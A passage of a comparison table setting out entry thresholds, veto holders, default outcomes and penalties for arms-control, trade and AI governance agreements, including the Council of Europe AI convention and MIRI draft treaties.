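| Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA | US, Britain, Soviet Union and any 40 others | Half of the Board members voting | The finding or referral waits | Referral to the Security Council; exit on three months' notice |
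| Chemical weapons | Any 65 states | 14 of the 41 council members | Challenge inspections go ahead | Loss of a vote; exit on 90 days' notice |
| Ozone | 11 states with two-thirds of consumption | Half of either the developing or the developed countries | Existing limits stay | Trade ban for outsiders, mostly help for violators |
| WTO | In practice the US and the European Community | Any member, on appointments | Rulings take effect, but vacancies stay empty | Retaliation by the winning state |
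| Intelsat | Two states in 1964; two-thirds of members with two-thirds of votes in 1973 | From 1973, the US with three allies | The 1964 terms continued until members replaced them | Loss of rights for not paying; leavers still owed money on signed contracts |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Any five states, three of them Council members | Any party, on the rules of procedure | The rules of procedure wait | No penalty for breaking the AI duties |
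| MacAskill's AGI project | Nine founders, led by the US | US on everything; any four founders on major decisions | The measure lapses | Loss of AI trade |
| MIRI, September draft | Every negotiating state, for lack of a threshold | Eight of the 15 council members | Smaller training runs go ahead after 30 days | Sanctions or strikes; leavers give up their chips |
| MIRI, November draft | Every negotiating state, but in practice the US and China | US or China | Training limits stay, but inspections do not happen | Sanctions or strikes; leavers give up their chips |
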